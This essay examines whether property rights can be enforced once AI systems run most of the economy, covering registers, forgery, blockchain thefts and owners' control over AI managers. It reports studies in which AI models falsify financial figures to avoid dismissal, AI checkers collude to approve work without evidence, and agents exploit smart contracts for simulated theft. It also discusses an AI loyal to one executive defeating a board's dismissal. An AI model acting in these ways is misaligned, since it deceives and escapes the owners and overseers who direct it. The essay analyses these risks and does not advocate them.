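# Whether property rights can be enforced in an economy run mainly by AI systems

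## What ownership consists of and who enforces it today

Property rights are rights over things such as land, machines, money, patents and shares in companies. An owner may use the thing, keep what it earns, stop others from using it, and sell it or give it away. These powers depend on the daily work of clerks who record who owns what, judges who settle disputes, and bailiffs and police officers who act against people who ignore the judges' rulings.

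So far, humans have done nearly all the work of enforcing ownership or have overseen the software that does it. In an AI-run economy, AI systems would do most of the work, including management and enforcement, and human labour would earn little. No country has such an economy yet. If one came about, people would presumably start with the deeds, shares and bank balances they hold now, but it is an open question whether those claims would still get them anything.

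### Legal title and actual control

The phrase "property rights" has two meanings, and a fair amount of the disagreement about AI and property comes from confusing them. In *The property rights model*, the economist Yoram Barzel (2012) calls the ability to enjoy a piece of property an economic right, and what the state assigns to a person a legal right. After a car is stolen, the owner still has the legal right to it, but the thief has the economic right because he can drive it.

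*Barzel on Property Rights* (Foss, 2007) quotes Barzel's definition of an economic right as the net value a person places on being able to consume an asset's services, directly or through exchange. Under this definition, the right depends on what people believe they can do, whatever the law entitles them to. Suppose someone has a claim to £1,000, expects a 90% chance of collecting it, and must pay £50 in fees either way. The claim is worth £850 to her. If her legal title stays the same but the chance she expects falls to 10%, the claim is worth £50.

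Other economists make a similar distinction. Barzel and Allen (2023), in *Economic Property Rights*, define the economic right as a person's expected ability to exercise a choice over a commodity, and add that this ability depends partly on legal and moral rights. Lueck and Miceli (2004) stress that courts cost money to use, so they uphold only some of the rights people have in practice. People also keep their possessions by locking them up, by custom, or because a neighbour would think badly of a thief.

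On Barzel's definition, a burglar who expects to keep a stolen painting has an economic right in it, though a judge would find no right at all. Cole and Grossman object in *The Meaning of Property Rights* that economists define property rights inconsistently and sometimes at odds with legal usage, which causes confusion between the disciplines and can bias economic analysis. Their objection to the word "right" is fair, but the gap Barzel identifies between legal rights and actual control exists whatever it is called. Two plainer terms avoid the dispute. Legal title is a claim to a thing that the law recognises, whoever controls it. Actual control is the ability to use a thing, take its income, keep others out or dispose of it, whatever the law says. Enforcement is everything that makes actual control follow legal title.

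*Economic Property Rights* describes a landlord and a tenant who talk past each other in a dispute over a pet because they mean different things by "right". The landlord claims a legal right to decide how people use the flat, while the tenant claims a natural right to keep an animal. Something similar happens when one writer predicts that shareholders will own the robot factories of the future and another replies that they will own nothing. The first may mean title and the second control, so both could be correct.

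Ownership can also be divided into separate rights. Foss mentions an older practice among economists of listing the rights to use an asset, to take what it produces, to dispose of it and to sell it. Four categories are enough here: use, income, exclusion and transfer. Different people can hold these rights in the same asset. A landlord collects the rent and can sell the building, but during the lease the tenant lives there and decides who may enter. A shareholder has even fewer of the everyday rights of an owner. She cannot borrow a lathe from the company's factory, but she gets a share of any income the company pays out, has some votes and can sell her shares.

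### A dividend and the chain behind it

That makes a share a good test case, and shares may also come to account for more of all wealth. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the essay at the centre of the recent debate, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect automation to raise the earnings of capital that firms hold but to do little for an ordinary house, which plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. Yet a householder can at least live in her house and lock the door, while a shareholder has nothing she can physically occupy or secure. If Trammell and Patel are right, wealth will move towards the kind of claim that depends most completely on other people, or other systems, doing their jobs.

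Suppose a woman in England owns shares in a company that has declared a final dividend. Her share of the dividend is £1,000, but the money does not arrive.

Her claim begins with the register of members, the company's list of its shareholders. A specialist firm usually keeps it, and a court will accept an entry as evidence of membership until someone proves it wrong. Many small investors are not on the register. It lists their broker's nominee company instead, and the broker keeps its own list of the investors whose shares the nominee holds. An AI system could take over almost all of this record-keeping, since it consists of checking identities, recording transfers and answering queries.

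Once a company's shareholders have approved a final dividend, English law treats it as a debt the company owes them. Someone in the finance department then has to instruct the bank to pay it. Most disputes end at this stage, when the company apologises and pays. An AI system could draw up the accounts, calculate each payment and send it, but it could also withhold the payment. English law still requires a company to have at least one human director, so a person would answer for the decision, even if they had only approved what the system proposed.

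If the company will not pay, the shareholder sues. Lawyers or the parties themselves prepare the papers, and a judge decides the case, or the court enters a default judgment if the company does not respond. AI systems could write the pleadings for both sides, search the evidence and draft the decision. However good their reasoning, they could not bind the parties without a change in the law, because that authority comes from the state. In practice, though, a judge who signs every AI draft has already handed over much of that authority.

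A judgment does not transfer money by itself. The shareholder can ask the court to order the company's bank to pay her from the company's account, or she can send a bailiff (for larger debts, a High Court enforcement officer) to take the company's goods and sell them. Complying with the bank order means changing figures in a ledger, so whatever system runs the ledger could carry it out at once or decline to. Seizing a lorry requires a person or machine in the yard, or a way to disable the lorry remotely.

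If the company's guards block the gate, an enforcement officer with a High Court writ can call on the police, who have a duty to assist. The armed forces can support the police as a last resort. AI systems could take over dispatch and surveillance and, with suitable machines, the use of force. An enforcer is a person, organisation or AI system that carries out judgments or keeps others out, by force if needed.

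Police very rarely have to enforce the payment of a dividend, and the system is meant to work that way. The finance department pays because it expects a court to order payment if it doesn't. The company takes the court's order seriously because it expects a bailiff to enforce it, and the bailiff can stay polite because the police can use force. Since the earlier steps depend mostly on the belief that the police would act, enforcement can weaken without any visible failure by the police. If the people or systems running companies came to doubt that anyone would enforce a court order, shareholders would notice missing payments long before a police officer refused an order.

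Today the links are also run by different people with different employers, so anyone who wanted to cheat the shareholder permanently would have to win over several of them. Some invented figures show what changes if one AI system does all the jobs. If each of the five links has a one-in-fifty chance of failing, independently of the rest, all five hold about 90% of the time. If a single system runs all five and either works or fails as a whole, again with a one-in-fifty chance of failing, the shareholder's claim holds 98% of the time. That is better for her on an average day, but when the system fails, every other claim in the economy fails too, and she has no working link to complain to.

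### Four roles for an AI system

An AI system could run assets, enforce property rules, hold claims, or make the rules. Writers on the subject often conflate these four roles, which matters because an owner can be secure against a system in one role and have no realistic defense against it in another.

The company's finance system in the example above runs an asset, which gives it a great deal of actual control but no title. Trammell and Patel imagine AI systems taking over this role so fully that entrepreneurs themselves are capital that owners hold and bequeath. They also point out that this wouldn't determine who owns the capital. A state could own every factory and still let AI entrepreneurs compete, launch products and respond to prices, while citizens received cash and made the political decisions. They call this arrangement communist only in the sense that the state owns the capital.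 The day-to-day economy might look much the same if private shareholders owned it instead.

Enforcement is the capacity that governments have most reason to watch. Trammell and Patel note that a ruling elite with a robotic army could suppress a revolution far more easily, since the army would obey even if the elite had no popular support. The same army could evict a squatter or protect one, so an owner can't tell whether her property is secure without knowing whom the army obeys and under what law.

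An AI system would hold claims if it owned property, or could make contracts and sue on them. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, the legal scholar Peter Salib describes AI systems as currently the property of the people who own them or the companies that make them. He thinks this regime makes catastrophe more likely, and would give sufficiently capable systems a small set of private-law rights. Guive Assadi makes a related case in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). Salib and his co-author Goldstein picture AI systems that still want to hire people, for example to maintain data centres. Assadi does not assume this. He allows that humans may live entirely off what they own, and expects AI systems to leave their property alone because seizing it might disrupt capital markets in general.

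Making the rules covers legislation, tax codes and the regulations that define what counts as property. An AI system might do this without a seat in parliament, by drafting a bill and briefing the members who vote on it. Unlike the other three powers, this one lets its holder extinguish a title without breaking the law. Even expropriation, the taking of property without the owner's consent and without full payment, can be lawful. The register, the court and the bailiff then keep working as before, but for the new owner.

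One system may act in several capacities. A model that manages a warehouse and also controls its locks and guards is both manager and enforcer. An owner who wants to dismiss it has to rely on some other enforcer to get into the building.

### How the debate developed

The economist Robin Hanson (2009) made an early version of the optimistic case in *Prefer Law to Values*. He suggested that living among far more capable machines would be like choosing a country to retire to, where one mainly wants the inhabitants to be law-abiding enough to respect a retiree's property. A commenter on the post replied that the law would also have to prevent any central power from forming, which had seldom happened in the past.

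For some years afterwards, the more common worry was economic. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) points to the industrial revolution, before which capital mostly meant farmland worked by tenants. Afterwards capital meant something else, and secure ownership of farmland no longer gave control of the new economy. This can happen without anyone breaking the law, because an owner can keep both title to and control of her fields while they lose their economic importance.

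L Rudolf L, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, reached nearly the opposite conclusion at the end of 2024 in an essay on capital, human ambition and AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work). As the blogger Scott Alexander summarises the argument in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, AI takes over all labour, including founding companies, so nobody rises through work any more. Everyone has about equally good AI investment advisers, so existing fortunes grow at about the same rate. The order of rich and poor on the day of the transition therefore becomes permanent, however fast the economy grows.

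That reasoning covers returns but not how owners collect them. A share in a data centre pays its holder only if somebody or something makes the operator hand over the money, and ownership extends only as far as it is physically enforced. If somebody or something else takes over that enforcement, the frozen ranking can suddenly change.

Trammell and Patel made the fullest version of the economic argument in December 2025, starting from the work of the French economist Thomas Piketty. Piketty held that inequality tends to grow without limit unless there is strong redistribution, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so accumulating capital used to lower its return and raise wages, which limited inequality. Capital's share of income in rich countries stayed mostly between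 20 and 40 percent. They argue that once machines can do everything the worker did, each new robot stays useful however many there are, so this limit disappears and capital's share rises towards the whole of income.

The distribution of income then comes to follow that of capital, which is far more unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel give 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They estimate well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies, of which the wealthiest 1% of households hold 54% and the poorer half hold 1%. Even if everyone had the same tax rate, saving rate and returns, and there were no shocks to anyone's wealth, they would expect the Gini coefficient for income to settle at about 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63,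 for South Africa in 2014. But they do not expect inequality to settle, because some people will save more than others and large investors can get into private firms that small ones cannot. Without heavy taxes on capital, they argue, nearly everything ends up with the most patient of those who were richest at the transition, or of their heirs.

Much of this is conditional. Trammell and Patel say they want to explore what follows if one accepts Piketty's model in a world where capital drives growth. In their account, the shocks that used to reduce inequality, such as large wars, disappear if people use AI to lock in a more stable world. They think redistribution should become easier, but only "as long as democracy lasts". They assume that property survives, and offer no argument that courts and registers will outlive the transition. They also treat private ownership as something a society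 would have to choose, and suggest that the main reason to keep it in an automated economy is to spread real power widely. If it fails to do that, they suggest, the state might as well own everything and share out the proceeds.

The assumption still matters a great deal, because these fortunes have to last for generations. If the risk of a general expropriation were only 1% a year, a claim would have about a 37% chance of surviving a century. Trammell and Patel expect families to rely more and more on trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital, but such trusts protect it only as far as courts hold trustees to their terms. Governments can also abolish such arrangements. Trammell and Patel note in a footnote that the fee tail, an old form of landholding that prevented heirs from selling an estate, kept wealth in the family more effectively than a modern trust does, but that most Western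 countries abolished it one to two centuries ago.

Critics pointed out the gap within days. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed premises he thought the essay had left unstated, among them that humans remain the main holders of capital, that they can still make sensible decisions about it when machines are smarter than they are, and that everyone continues to respect private property at any scale. He wrote that the conclusion follows by basic mathematics if all the premises hold, but he saw no reason to grant them. He also found it odd that an essay recommending heavy taxes on wealth presumes secure property, since he regards such taxes as a mild way of not respecting it. By Mowshowitz's account, Patel later said that readers had misunderstood him and that inequality was itself the problem, which does not address the assumption that property stays secure.

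Several of the people Zvi quotes were blunter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of catastrophe from AI for two decades, compared a human title deed to an index card reading "I OWN YOU" that someone waves at the sea. The comparison assumes that a deed would have no more effect on AI systems than on the sea, which is the point in dispute. Companies design AI systems and try, with mixed success, to make them follow instructions and law. If that effort fails, Yudkowsky's comparison is about right, but if it succeeds, a deed can still affect what AI systems do. Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that property has not held up well through changes of this size before. The fee tail partly supports him, though in that case the law changed the form of ownership and left most of the land with its owners.

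Zvi sees a problem whether or not AI systems are allowed to own property. If they aren't, they will find it hard to transact, which is awkward in an economy they run. If they are, he expects them to end up with all the capital, even if no one takes what humans own, because the most capable investors will earn the best returns. He also suggests that if humans did not lose their wealth fast enough this way, AI systems might agree among themselves to take it while still respecting one another's property.

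The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Zvi also quotes, thought it strange that AI could become so capable yet remain subject to human control and to property law as people understood it in 2025. He thought two other outcomes were more likely. In one, humans lose control of the AI, and legal title has no effect because no enforcer honors it. In the other, humans keep control, AI brings abundance, and people change their views on what anyone should be able to own.

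## Proving who owns what: registers, keys and forged evidence

An enforcer willing to honour legal title still has to know who holds it. A bailiff sent to clear squatters out of a house can't tell them from the owner by looking. Societies therefore keep registers, authoritative lists of who owns what that officials, banks and buyers can consult. AI systems can help a thief get the wrong name onto a register, or drain an account protected only by code.

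### How a land register works

The model case is land title that a state guarantees. HM Land Registry's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) puts the register for England and Wales at more than 27 million titles, covering over 90% of the land. In English law, an entry in the register confers legal ownership, so a buyer becomes the legal owner of a house when the registry changes the name, which may be some time after she has paid and moved in. She and her bank can rely on the register instead of tracing the seller's title back through old deeds.

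To sell, an owner normally signs a deed of transfer in front of a witness. The lawyers on each side check their clients' identities, and the buyer's lawyer applies to HM Land Registry, which compares the application with the existing entry. The registry receives about 18,000 requests a day to change or add an entry, and software already handles some of the simple ones. The registry also uses AI on a related register of planning conditions and other local restrictions. For one London borough, four people using an AI tool did in four weeks a job that the registry estimated would otherwise have taken 20 people three months.

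Mistakes still get into the register, and the registry or a court can correct them. But two innocent people may claim the same house. A court will generally not correct the register against a registered owner who is in possession unless she agrees, her own fraud or carelessness helped cause the mistake, or leaving the entry alone would be unjust. Whoever loses out can claim compensation from the state. HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 39* explains that a claimant need not show that the registry caused the mistake or that anybody was at fault.

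This guarantee makes the register safe to rely on, but it also gives people less reason to check. HM Land Registry's *Recovering indemnity payments* (2017) describes how a lender called Swift lent money to a forger against a house while the true owner was living in it. Asking the occupier one question would have exposed the fraud. In 2015 the Court of Appeal held that the guarantee still covered the forged mortgage.

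### One theft in three systems

In a case reported in Estates Gazette, a property magazine, a theft of this kind went undiscovered for about two years. In April 2001 someone forged a man's name on a transfer of his house, and by July the register listed a new owner. That owner sold the house in January 2003 for £223,000, of which a bank supplied £189,550. The man discovered in April 2003 that he no longer owned it, although he had known earlier that his title deeds had gone to a solicitor he had never heard of.

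The law has changed since then. Today, the owner might detect the forgery early if he had signed up for the registry's free alerts, which tell him when someone applies to change his entry. A court or the registry could reverse the change. If the buyer had already moved in, she would probably keep the house and the owner would get compensation. If the owner got the house back, the buyer and her bank could claim compensation instead. Either way, most of the loss falls on the state, which can try to recover it from the forger.

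The state can reduce the owner's compensation if he ignored warning signs. If he doesn't get the house back, the law caps the payment at what the house was worth when the mistake was made, plus interest. If house prices have doubled since then, he would receive about half of what the house is now worth, before interest.

Suppose the thief takes the same sum in a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for ordinary money, usually one dollar. The token is recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. Anyone who knows the owner's private key, a long secret number, can transfer the token. The victim can see the transfer on the public ledger, but it looks the same as a payment she meant to make, and no clerk has checked who sent it.

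A victim's best hope of recovering stolen stablecoins is the issuer. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest dollar stablecoins, can both freeze tokens at a given address, and Tether can destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements. That undoes the theft if the issuer acts before the thief swaps the tokens for something else. Otherwise the victim bears the loss, since no public fund would compensate her. Issuers can also freeze an honest owner's money, on their own initiative or because a state has told them to.

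The computers that maintain Bitcoin's ledger accept any payment signed with the right key, whether the owner, a thief or an AI agent signed it. English courts treat bitcoin as property, so a judge can declare that stolen coins still belong to the victim and order the thief to return them. But Bitcoin has no issuer, so nobody can carry out that order on the ledger without the thief's key. Unless the police catch the thief, or he deposits the coins at an exchange that obeys the court, he keeps control of coins that legally belong to the victim.

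### The DAO and the record people agree on

The people who run a blockchain can agree to rewrite it. Bitcoin's users have never done so to return stolen coins, but the users of Ethereum, its largest rival, did in 2016.

The DAO was an investment fund that existed as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to its code. Investors put in about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. The fund's terms gave the code priority over any description of it in words. In June 2016 an attacker exploited the fact that the code paid out a withdrawal before updating the balance. By repeating the same withdrawal, the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker said the money was rightfully his because the code had allowed every step.

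A delay in the fund's own code kept the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks. In that time Ethereum's developers, without a court order, wrote new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim their money. On 20 July most of the people running the network's computers switched to the new version, an event known as a fork, and most exchanges and users followed. A minority refused because they thought a ledger that people could rewrite after a theft was no better than a bank's. They kept the old record going under the name Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the coins.

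So one person owned 3.6 million coins on one ledger and none on the other, and both ledgers ran exactly as their software specified. The code couldn't settle which record counted, so exchanges, wallet makers and investors did, by choosing which ledger to call Ethereum and what to pay for its coins. Such disputes are rare. The DAO held about a seventh of all ether, and when a bug locked up half a million ether in 2017, Ethereum's users declined to change the ledger again. But if AI systems came to run most of the computers and make most of the trades, their choice of ledger would decide which record counted, and a person could hold a valid key to coins on a ledger that nobody accepts any more.

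### AI agents and contracts that hold money

The DAO's attacker needed rare skill to find the flaw. Since late 2025, several groups have measured how well AI agents do the same work, always using simulated copies of blockchains so that nobody loses money.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, tested ten AI models on contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025, then tested two of the models on new contracts with no known flaws. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) followed in February with a test on flaws that human auditors had found. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) used only thefts more recent than the models, because models may have read about older flaws in training. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated Anthropic's test with thefts from 2026. In June, *CyberChainBench*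 (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) told agents where each flaw was and measured how much of the original thief's profit they could match.

| Test | Cases | Result | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, all past thefts | 405 | 207 exploited (51%), ten models together | $550.1 million |
| Xiao and colleagues, thefts after the models' training data ended | 34 | 19 exploited (56%), three models together | $4.6 million |
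| Xiao and colleagues, new contracts | 2,849 | 2 exploited | $3,694 |
| OpenAI | 117 flaws in the full set | Best agent scored 71% on exploitation | No dollar figure |
| Peng and colleagues | 22 | None exploited, five agents | None |
| Cheng and colleagues | 12 | All exploited by the best model | $35 million |
| Huang and colleagues | 200 | Best agent averaged 43.7% of the original profit | $57.4 million |

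The dollar totals depend heavily on how much money a few contracts happened to hold. Two thefts account for 92% of the $4.6 million. The cost of an attempt is a better guide to the risk owners face. GPT-5 searched the 2,849 new contracts for $3,476, an average of $1.22 each, which left a profit of about $109 for each of the two flaws. That profit is small, but an attacker can repeat the search whenever a better or cheaper model comes out. In the June test, the best agent cost $2.39 per case, while a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek cost $0.37 and still took $44.7 million. The agents in that test knew where to look, which gave them an advantage.

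Xiao and colleagues wrote to the developers about one of the two new flaws and got no reply. An anonymous well-wisher eventually rescued the money and returned it to its owners. The researchers found nobody to contact about the other flaw, and four days after the agent discovered it, a thief found it too and took about $1,000.

Peng and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. Their best agent spotted 65% of the flaws, but none of the five could turn one into a working theft. The set-up probably explains part of the difference. Their agents had to gather what they needed from the blockchain and assemble the attack unaided, whereas Anthropic's original test gave the agent the contract's code and balances and a million coins to start with, and counted the best of eight tries. Peng and colleagues' tests in March also didn't include Claude Mythos Preview, the model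 that succeeded on all 12 thefts in May. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits smart contracts, found that OpenAI's data included at least four flaws labelled "high severity" that nobody could exploit in practice. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the risk for any given contract, but agents clearly can carry out real thefts from start to finish, and cheaply.

Owners can use the same agents to find flaws before thieves do, but fixing the flaws is harder. The best overall agent in the test by Huang and colleagues produced a working repair in 23.4% of cases, and many contracts can't be repaired at all. Of the 541 past thefts they collected, 388 hit contracts with no mechanism for replacing the code. A developer can build one in, but whoever holds the key to it can then rewrite the contract to pay himself, so the owner has to trust the keyholder.

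### When anyone can forge the evidence

A thief who can't break a ledger can still deceive the people who use it, and one pessimistic argument about AI and wealth starts from this. For most of history, a written lie was as easy to produce as the truth, so people relied on reputations and institutions. Photographs, recordings and video then gave courts evidence that was harder to fake, but AI makes faking it easy. An owner who can't find out what she owns, or prove it, could lose everything even while governments, companies and police carry on as usual.

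Suppose malware on the phone of the shareholder from the dividend example controls what she sees. Her broker's app and the news pages she opens show that the shares have collapsed, and when she rings the broker, a cloned voice confirms it. Meanwhile, the company pays her dividend into an account that the thief has opened in her name. She doesn't ask anyone to enforce her claim because she doesn't know she has one. Insiders could also cheat shareholders more subtly, without malware, by selling the company cheaply to another firm they own or paying themselves salaries in place of dividends, through deals too complicated for small shareholders to follow. The law already forbids much of this, but a shareholder has to discover it before she can sue.

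A thief who uses malware to fool an owner has to cut her off from every accurate source of information and keep her cut off. The register itself is unchanged, and she can check it from another device or in person at an office. Forged evidence is much more dangerous when it also fools the registrar.

Forged evidence has so far seldom defeated the land registry's checks in England and Wales. HM Land Registry's *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025) reports that 86 of 4,429,092 applications in 2024-25 were identified as fraudulent. The following year the registry prevented 63 fraudulent registrations out of 4,615,622 applications, though the two counts may not be on quite the same basis. In 2025-26 it paid five claims for fraud and forgery, totalling about £933,000 including costs. The largest was £580,183 for a forged transfer. All 775 claims that year cost £2.4 million,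 compared with £8 million for 1,003 claims in 2015-16. If easily made fakes were already defeating the registry's checks on a large scale, these sums would probably be rising well above their old level.

Fraud payments may still rise, because fraud takes time to come to light. The registry received nine new fraud claims worth just over £6 million in 2025-26, though claims often settle for less than their face value, and two older ones worth £985,000 ended with no payment. The registry could absorb an increase. A hundredfold rise in fraud payments would take a little under a fifth of its yearly income of about £500 million. A thousandfold rise would cost nearly twice that income, and the state would have to find the money elsewhere or weaken the guarantee.

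American figures cover a broader range of fraud. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses from these scams for 2025, and lists forged identity documents and cloned voices among the methods. Those losses are about 4% of the total in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Inman's *FBI report online real estate fraud is on the rise* (2026) puts losses from property-related fraud at more than $275 million, which is higher than in 2023 or 2024 but well below the $397 million of 2022. That category consists of investment, rental and timeshare fraud, so it is weak evidence about stolen titles. Complaints are also a poor way to count synthetic identities, which fraudsters invent by combining real and false details, because the invented person can't complain and a lender may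 write off the unpaid loan as ordinary bad debt.

Digital signatures protect against forgery without relying on anyone to spot a fake. The signer uses a private key to compute a number from the document, and anyone can check that number with the matching public key. If even one word of the document changes, the check fails. An AI system that can imitate any face or voice still can't produce a valid signature without the private key, as long as the underlying mathematics holds. HM Land Registry now accepts qualified electronic signatures, which require a supervised provider to verify the signer's identity first, and it expects them to make witnesses unnecessary for digital deeds.

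A thief would then have to steal the key or deceive the provider. With one convincing false passport, he could get as many valid signatures as he liked. An honest owner who loses her key has to pass the same identity check to get a new one. If an AI system does the checking, her title to the house depends on whether it identifies her correctly.

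## Whether owners control assets that AI systems run

A correct entry in a register protects an owner against rival claimants, but it protects her much less against whoever runs the asset for her. Most large companies already belong to people who take no part in running them, and lawyers and economists have a well-developed account of the problems this causes. Several parts of that account would change if the managers were AI systems.

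### What shareholders decide and what managers decide

Staff, suppliers, lenders and the tax authorities have fixed claims on a company's money. Shareholders are paid last and own whatever remains, which economists call the residual. Because they bear the risk that little or nothing will be left, they also get the final say on a few large matters. In an English company, the directors normally run the business and shareholders can't tell the finance department which bills to pay, but shareholders can remove a director by a simple majority of the votes cast.

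The manager knows more about the business than the owners do. That is why they hired him, and it also lets him hide things from them. If he cares only about money, he will divert the company's funds when his gain is greater than the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. In symbols, he diverts when

G > p × F

where G is the gain, p is the chance of detection and F is everything detection would cost him, including whatever he has to give back. If he can take £100,000 and has a one-in-five chance of detection, any penalty above £500,000 should deter him. Many managers are more honest than this, but owners pay for audits because of the ones who aren't.

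Weak audits may achieve less than the formula suggests. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models people who can either earn a credential or fake it, and whose risk of detection depends on what they fake but not on how much. As that risk rises, they fake just as much as before until faking becomes unprofitable, and then they stop altogether.

### What changes when the manager is an AI system

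Suppose an owner's accountant can check 1,000 randomly chosen payments a month. If a company run by people makes 5,000 payments a month, the accountant has a 20% chance of checking any given bad payment. If an AI system takes over and makes five million a month, the chance falls to 0.02%, and the penalty needed to deter a £100,000 theft rises from £500,000 to £500 million. Random checks would almost certainly miss a single bad payment of ordinary size, but they can still detect widespread fraud. If 5,000 of the five million payments were bad, the accountant would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one.

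A manager's behaviour also depends on how likely he thinks an audit is. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a firm that repeatedly sees audits fail to happen concludes that the inspector can't carry them out, and then even a hard-working inspector deters very little. A completed audit, even one that finds nothing wrong, can interrupt this loss of deterrence because it shows that the inspector can still do the job.

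Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that fines and prison deter people because people want money and freedom, while AI agents do not value either by default. A developer could train an agent to care about its own money, but its interests would then compete with its owner's, which is the problem penalties are supposed to solve. An agent trained to value its own freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

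Some AI systems respond to threats, but not always in a way that helps the owner. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes a simulation in which an AI model manages a company's finances and reports yearly results to the board. The researchers told each model that consecutive losses would lead to its dismissal and that it might not be fully monitored. All four models reported accurately for the first two years. For the third year, two of them gave the board false figures in 40% of runs, another did so in 60%, and only one was accurate in every run. The percentages are all multiples of 20, which suggests very few runs per model, so the exact rates are unreliable. But the threat of dismissal, which is the main power shareholders have over a board, seems to have given the models a reason to lie.

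An AI manager with no interests of its own might never steal. Kolt quotes legal writing from long before current systems, which held that computers do not embezzle. He thinks the problem with AI agents is often incompetence. When the AI company Anthropic had an agent run a small shop in its office, the agent turned down good offers, let people talk it into stocking tungsten cubes and sold goods at a loss. Incompetence can lose an owner as much money as theft, and penalties do not make an incompetent manager competent.

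### The gap between doing and checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a whole model of the economy on the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can afford to check. Each task in the model has two costs. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking it is

c = w × t / S

where w is the wage of an expert checker, t is the time before anyone can tell whether the work was good, and S is the expert's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment in a start-up can take years. The formula charges for the whole wait because the expert remains answerable for the result until it is known. Experience makes checking faster, but if wages more than double when experience doubles, the best experts still cost more per task.

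Firms in the model automate a task when an AI system costs less than a human worker. They check the result only if checking costs less than the amount they have set aside for it. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks AI systems can do affordably minus the share people can affordably check. If the shares are 70% and 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points. The gap can understate how many tasks are automated but unchecked, because some of the tasks people can check may be ones AI systems can't do. In this example, anywhere from 30% to 60% of all tasks could be automated and unchecked. The model therefore also includes the share of tasks that are both automated and checkable.

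Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen. Adding computers increases the amount of work done almost immediately, but training an expert takes years, and the junior jobs in which experts used to learn are among the first to disappear. Experts who correct an AI system's mistakes also produce the data that trains its successor.

Their example of an AI-run hedge fund shows what this could mean for an owner. The fund earns steady returns by taking risks that do not appear in any report, so it looks excellent until it collapses. Nobody steals anything. The fund does well on everything its owners can measure, which does not include those risks.

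Catalini and colleagues' model is theoretical, and they do not measure the gap in any real industry. In their account, experts work where failure is expensive and somebody is liable for it, so a large and valuable asset would still get serious scrutiny. Small shareholders are worse placed, because someone who owns 0.01% of a company gains only £100 when an investigation recovers £1 million, and so is unlikely to pay for one.

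### AI systems as auditors

An owner could use an AI auditor to read all five million payments instead of depending on a random sample. Several auditors would be better still, provided they make different mistakes. According to *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), if auditors err independently, the chance that a false claim gets past all of them is the product of their individual chances of missing it. Three auditors that each catch 80% of false claims would together miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three miss exactly the same claims, they would together miss 20%, no better than one auditor alone.

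Catalini and colleagues think AI auditors are likely to miss the errors that matter, because an auditor trained on the same data as the AI manager will tend to find the same false statements plausible. Checking still looks cheap and thorough, so firms automate more. In their model, the shared errors multiply the rate at which AI systems drift from what people intended. They assume this multiplier is large but don't estimate it.

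AI checkers can also learn to approve each other's work too readily. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studied pairs of AI agents that had got used to approving each other's work for a reward. In one exploratory test, the researchers blocked all messages and logs, so the agents had no evidence to justify approval. Agents with a history of collusion still approved in 50 of 60 cases, compared with 5 of 60 for agents without that history. When an auditor then asked each agent whether its partner's complete log had arrived, none of them covered for the partner. The test used only one model, GPT-6-Luna, and others may behave differently, but the results suggest that replacing checkers often and having an outsider ask them direct questions would be simple precautions.

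There is some evidence that frequent audits help too. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found that they curbed self-serving behaviour in language models, though the models were small and the paper makes no claim about real economies. Human auditors of human-run companies also share training, employers and blind spots, and owners still find them worth paying for. An AI auditor from a different developer, with access to bank records that the manager can't edit, would probably catch a good deal that human auditors never had time to check.

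### A chief executive who will not leave

Perfect information helps an owner only if the owner can act on it. Suppose a company's chief executive has an AI system that is loyal to him personally and runs the company's payments, computers and buildings. If the board voted to dismiss him, as it has the right to do, it might not be able to make him leave.

When the board of an ordinary company dismisses an executive, he has little choice but to comply. The bank stops accepting his signature, the IT department cancels his passwords and the staff take their instructions from someone else. If one AI system does the work of the IT department and the staff and obeys only him, the board's vote changes nothing inside the company. The board then has to rely on outsiders such as the bank, the companies register, the suppliers and finally a court.

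Owners can lose control of a company even when no AI is involved. In June 2020 the board of Arm China, a joint venture of the British chip designer Arm, voted to remove its chief executive, Allen Wu. He stayed in charge for almost two years because he held the company's official seal, which makes documents binding on a Chinese company. The owners' title gave them little control until April 2022, when the authorities settled the dispute in their favour by registering a new legal representative.

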